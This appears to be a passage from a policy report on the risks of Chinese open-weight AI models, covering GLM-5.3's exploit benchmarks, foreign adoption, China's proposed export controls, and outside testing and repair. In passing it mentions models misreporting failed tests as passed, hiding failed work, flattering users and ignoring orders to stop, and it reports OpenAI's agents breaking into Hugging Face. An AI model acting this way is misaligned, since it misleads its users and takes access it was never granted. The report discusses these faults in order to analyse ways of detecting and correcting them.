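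Part of that skill was unplanned. Z.ai had trained the model to find weaknesses in software, and its score on CyberGym, which tests that ability, rose to 84.5%, slightly ahead of the best American models in Z.ai's own comparison. But the model also became much better at turning weaknesses into working attacks, scoring 54.4% on ExploitBench, against 24.4% for its predecessor. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai had not aimed for this second improvement, which came about because the model learned to do whatever its training rewarded.

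A model with an unexpected ability may use it only when asked, so the ability is not necessarily an alignment failure. The main danger is misuse. But an unexpected ability does show that a developer may not know what a model can do until training ends, which is a good argument for a delay before release.

Two weeks may not be long enough. Partners can find common problems in that time and Z.ai can strengthen the safeguards. If somebody found a serious fault in the third week, after publication, the company could release a better version but not withdraw the first. Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over how people changed or used the model once the weights were public. OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to register to use their most capable hacking models, and can revoke access later.

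Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned on 17 August that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with the developers of those models, and its own agents had broken into Hugging Face only weeks before. Earlier tests are also somewhat reassuring. The American and British government institutes for AI safety tested Kimi K3, then the leading open model, and it did not achieve the most severe kind of attack in any of 41 ExploitBench tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it in 20 on average. GLM-5.3's higher score suggests that this gap was closing.

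### How far Chinese models have spread

A fault in a Chinese open-weight model would spread beyond China, because American companies use these models too. The Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on this use on 20 November 2026. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) says that both start-ups and large companies choose the models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and good. The chairmen's examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

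A fault could travel through several layers of products. Suppose a Chinese model tended to report that software tests had passed when they had failed. A coding tool built on it might inherit the fault, and the tool's customers might ship broken software without having heard of the original model. Retraining along the way could remove the fault, or only make it rarer and harder to find.

The chairmen call the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure and build up American open models instead, but those would be just as hard to recall. A delay of years would matter for more than espionage, because it would multiply the harm from any fault. But a company could address most faults without removing the model, by installing a corrected version or putting a filter in front of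 the old one.

Commercial need helps to explain why Chinese companies give away such strong models. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* points out that a shortage of advanced chips makes it hard for them to serve many users while also training the next model. If customers run the models on their own computers, the developer needs fewer chips. But the developer also gets fewer records of how its models behave in use, so wide adoption provides less feedback to the company best placed to act on it.

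Poorer countries may depend on these models even more. In July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which promises to narrow the gap in AI between rich and developing countries (Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*). A ministry in a small country could get a capable system cheaply, but it might have nobody who could tell whether the system was misbehaving and no obvious office in China to contact.

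Hosted American models also spread faults across borders, and faster, since a single update changes what users see on several continents. But OpenAI or Google can usually reverse the update.

### What the export controls can stop

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed new limits on technology exports, 23 of which concern AI. Exporters have to register in the meantime. Many people abroad feared that China was about to cut off its open models. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026) that losing them could devastate start-ups and research institutions that rely on them.

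The proposal is narrower than that. It would restrict the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ calculations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's ten most capable.

Models trained on data that the state classes as important would also need a licence, and those trained on "core" national data could not leave the country. The magazine 南风窗 notes that Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max exceed the size limit, but that their open versions would be exempt as technology already in the public domain.

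People abroad could also keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) says the rules are aimed at transferring the technology itself or running it on servers overseas. New open releases would get automatic licences, and by 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered theirs.

None of the three conditions concerns how a model behaves, so a small model that lied about its work would not need a licence. The registration could help with repairs, because officials would know which foreign companies had licensed a model and could warn them of a fault, but they would not know who had simply downloaded it.

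Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can work only at the right points in the chain, since developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. A government that wanted to keep faulty models from spreading would have to test them before publication, which China doesn't require. AI Safety in China summarises a *Science* article in which a group of Chinese legal scholars and company experts wrote that the country's rules concentrate on service providers and exempt open-sourcing. The group recommended more caution with frontier models because of possible "extreme risks" from misuse.

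### Can outsiders find and fix the faults?

Supporters of open models reply that publishing the weights makes faults easier to find. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, argues that training a leading model takes tens of thousands of processors but testing one takes far fewer. Universities, small companies and governments can therefore examine an open model and reproduce its faults without relying on the developer's word.

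Much of the evidence about Chinese models' misbehaviour comes from researchers outside the companies that made them. Outsiders can test closed models too, but usually on the company's terms, as METR found at OpenAI. Anyone can test a published copy of Qwen without the company's permission. The copy also stays the same, so a second laboratory can check the first one's result years later, when a hosted model may have changed or disappeared.

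Open models can also help investigate and find faults in other systems. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents after American models refused to help because of their safeguards. Z.ai claims its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws in widely used software, over 1,000 of them serious. But these flaws are in ordinary programs, and finding them is different from discovering that the model itself deceives people.

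The argument is weaker on repair. Chinese researchers have tried to build protection into the weights before release. According to AI Safety in China, a method from the South China University of Technology makes a model lose its general ability to follow instructions if somebody retrains it for harmful purposes, leaving the attacker with a useless model. This could reduce misuse of copies that nobody can recall, but it would not correct a model that flatters its users or hides failed work.

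An outsider who finds a way to correct such a fault can publish an improved version within hours, but the offices with the old version have to hear about it, trust a stranger's changes and install them. Ordinary software has the same difficulty, which is partly addressed by public databases of known flaws that administrators can check against the programs they run. The industry ministry already keeps one, and used it to issue advice on OpenClaw. Adding entries for models that falsify reports or ignore orders to stop would take little work, and a hospital could then look up its own copy even if the developer didn't know the hospital was using it.
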